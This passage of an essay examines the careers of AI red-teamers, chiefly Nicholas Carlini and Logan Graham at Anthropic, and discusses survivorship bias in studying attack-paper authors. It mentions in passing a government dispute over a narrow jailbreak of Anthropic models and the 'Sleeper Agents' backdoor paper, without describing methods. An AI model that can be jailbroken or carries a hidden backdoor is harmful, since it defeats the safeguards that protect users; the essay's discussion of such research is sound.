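That June, Carlini, who had warned his colleagues against releasing Mythos, was in Washington helping Anthropic get Mythos 5 and Fable 5 back online. According to an Axios report that Willison discussed, one way to satisfy the government was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, which might not be achievable, for reasons Carlini had spent much of his career demonstrating. Anthropic argued that the government had reacted to "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that worked for some requests but did not defeat the safeguards in general.

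A person who has broken dozens of defences can explain that distinction with more authority than a chief executive whose revenue depends on it. JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington* makes the same point about his credibility, but it reworks other outlets' reporting with help from Anthropic's AI, so it is weak evidence of what officials thought of him. These accounts also leave out what he told the officials and whether he changed anyone's mind.

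### Logan Graham

Graham, who went to Washington with him, reached a more senior position by a different route. His CV, on the US Congress's website, lists no attack papers from before he joined Anthropic. He studied economics in Canada, went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, and did a doctorate on machine learning, causality and interpretability (the study of why a model gives the answers it does).

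His technical work before Anthropic was mostly building. At X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, he was the first hire on a project combining machine learning with biology. He created a model for agriculture there and led three researchers. At Babylon Health, a medical technology company, he wrote an open-source library for reasoning about cause and effect.

From July 2020 to July 2022 he advised the British prime minister on AI, research funding and technology security. He writes that he conceived and wrote the UK's National AI Strategy and oversaw strategies on defence AI and biosecurity. Four months after leaving Downing Street he became head of the Frontier Red Team. By his own account he designed the first system for testing whether advanced models threaten national security, and built up the team, along with dozens of outside contractors. He has since co-authored, with many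 others, the attack paper "Sleeper Agents" and the defence paper on constitutional classifiers.

A person can evidently lead breakers without a record of finding flaws. One explanation is that in 2022 hardly anyone had tested whether a language model could help with a biological weapon, so Anthropic could not have hired someone with years of experience. A person who had worked on biosecurity policy and understood machine learning was a sensible choice. The job also involves briefing governments, which Graham had learned to do while working in one.

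His appointment suggests that Anthropic thought breaking was important, since it chose someone used to advising a prime minister to lead that work. But the job was probably the most prominent one a breaker could have hoped for, and it went to someone who wasn't a breaker. It is unclear whether Anthropic would let someone who had never trained a large model run its pre-training team. If it wouldn't, it requires a specialist's record from those who lead builders but not from those who lead breakers.

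### Influence, freedom and authority

Carlini and Graham both have a great deal of public influence. Officials meet them, and journalists write about them. They differ in their power over research. Carlini has unusual freedom to choose his own research, but his title gives him no authority over other people's. Graham directs a team and its contractors, though the team's purpose limits what they can study.

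Carlini is free to work on what he thinks is important because he is able to leave. Other employers wanted him, and he openly called the power to dictate his own terms a huge privilege. An evaluator with a family, a work visa and no famous papers can't bargain in the same way, even if she is just as good at her job. Authority that comes with a post also lets a researcher work on what she thinks is important, and it is more secure because the next person to hold the post will have it too.

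Wallace probably has less public influence than Carlini, but he may have more effect on how OpenAI's models behave because his team helps train them.

Zico Kolter, one of Zou's doctoral supervisors, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and co-founded Gray Swan. He also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, so he may have more formal say over OpenAI's releases than any of the six first authors. He is in neither sample, because he was not first author on the attack paper and a board member does not count as the head of a research team. A slightly different rule would have included him, and adding someone that influential matters in samples this small.

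Kolter would also be hard to classify. He works on robustness and the security of language models, but also on how data affects models and on new designs for neural networks. Wallace is hard to classify too. Of ten papers he has chosen as representative of his work, five are attacks, four present methods, and one criticises a method developed by others. A department might see him as a breaker with some useful methods, while a company might see him as a builder who understands attacks. Putting such people into a single category could make the evidence favour either hypothesis, depending on the category chosen.

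### The people missing from both samples

Both samples have survivorship bias. The six papers are famous, and their authors had good prospects whatever they did next. Even if all six first authors had become chief scientists, a doctoral student with one little-read attack paper could not judge her own chances from their careers. The backward sample is more biased because it includes only people who reached the top.

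One remedy is to follow everybody who wrote an attack paper for a particular conference, including the middle authors. The 2021 paper on extracting training data from a language model had about a dozen authors. Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and Herbert-Voss were among them, but the others' careers matter just as much. People who wrote defence papers for the same conference would be the comparison group. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other eventually led research teams, a study would need about 200 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

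Even that would cover only people who publish. An evaluator whose careful tests mostly find nothing has no famous paper to trace, and a contractor under a non-disclosure agreement may have no public record. Managers also find these breakers the hardest to assess, so their careers are probably less successful than those in either table.
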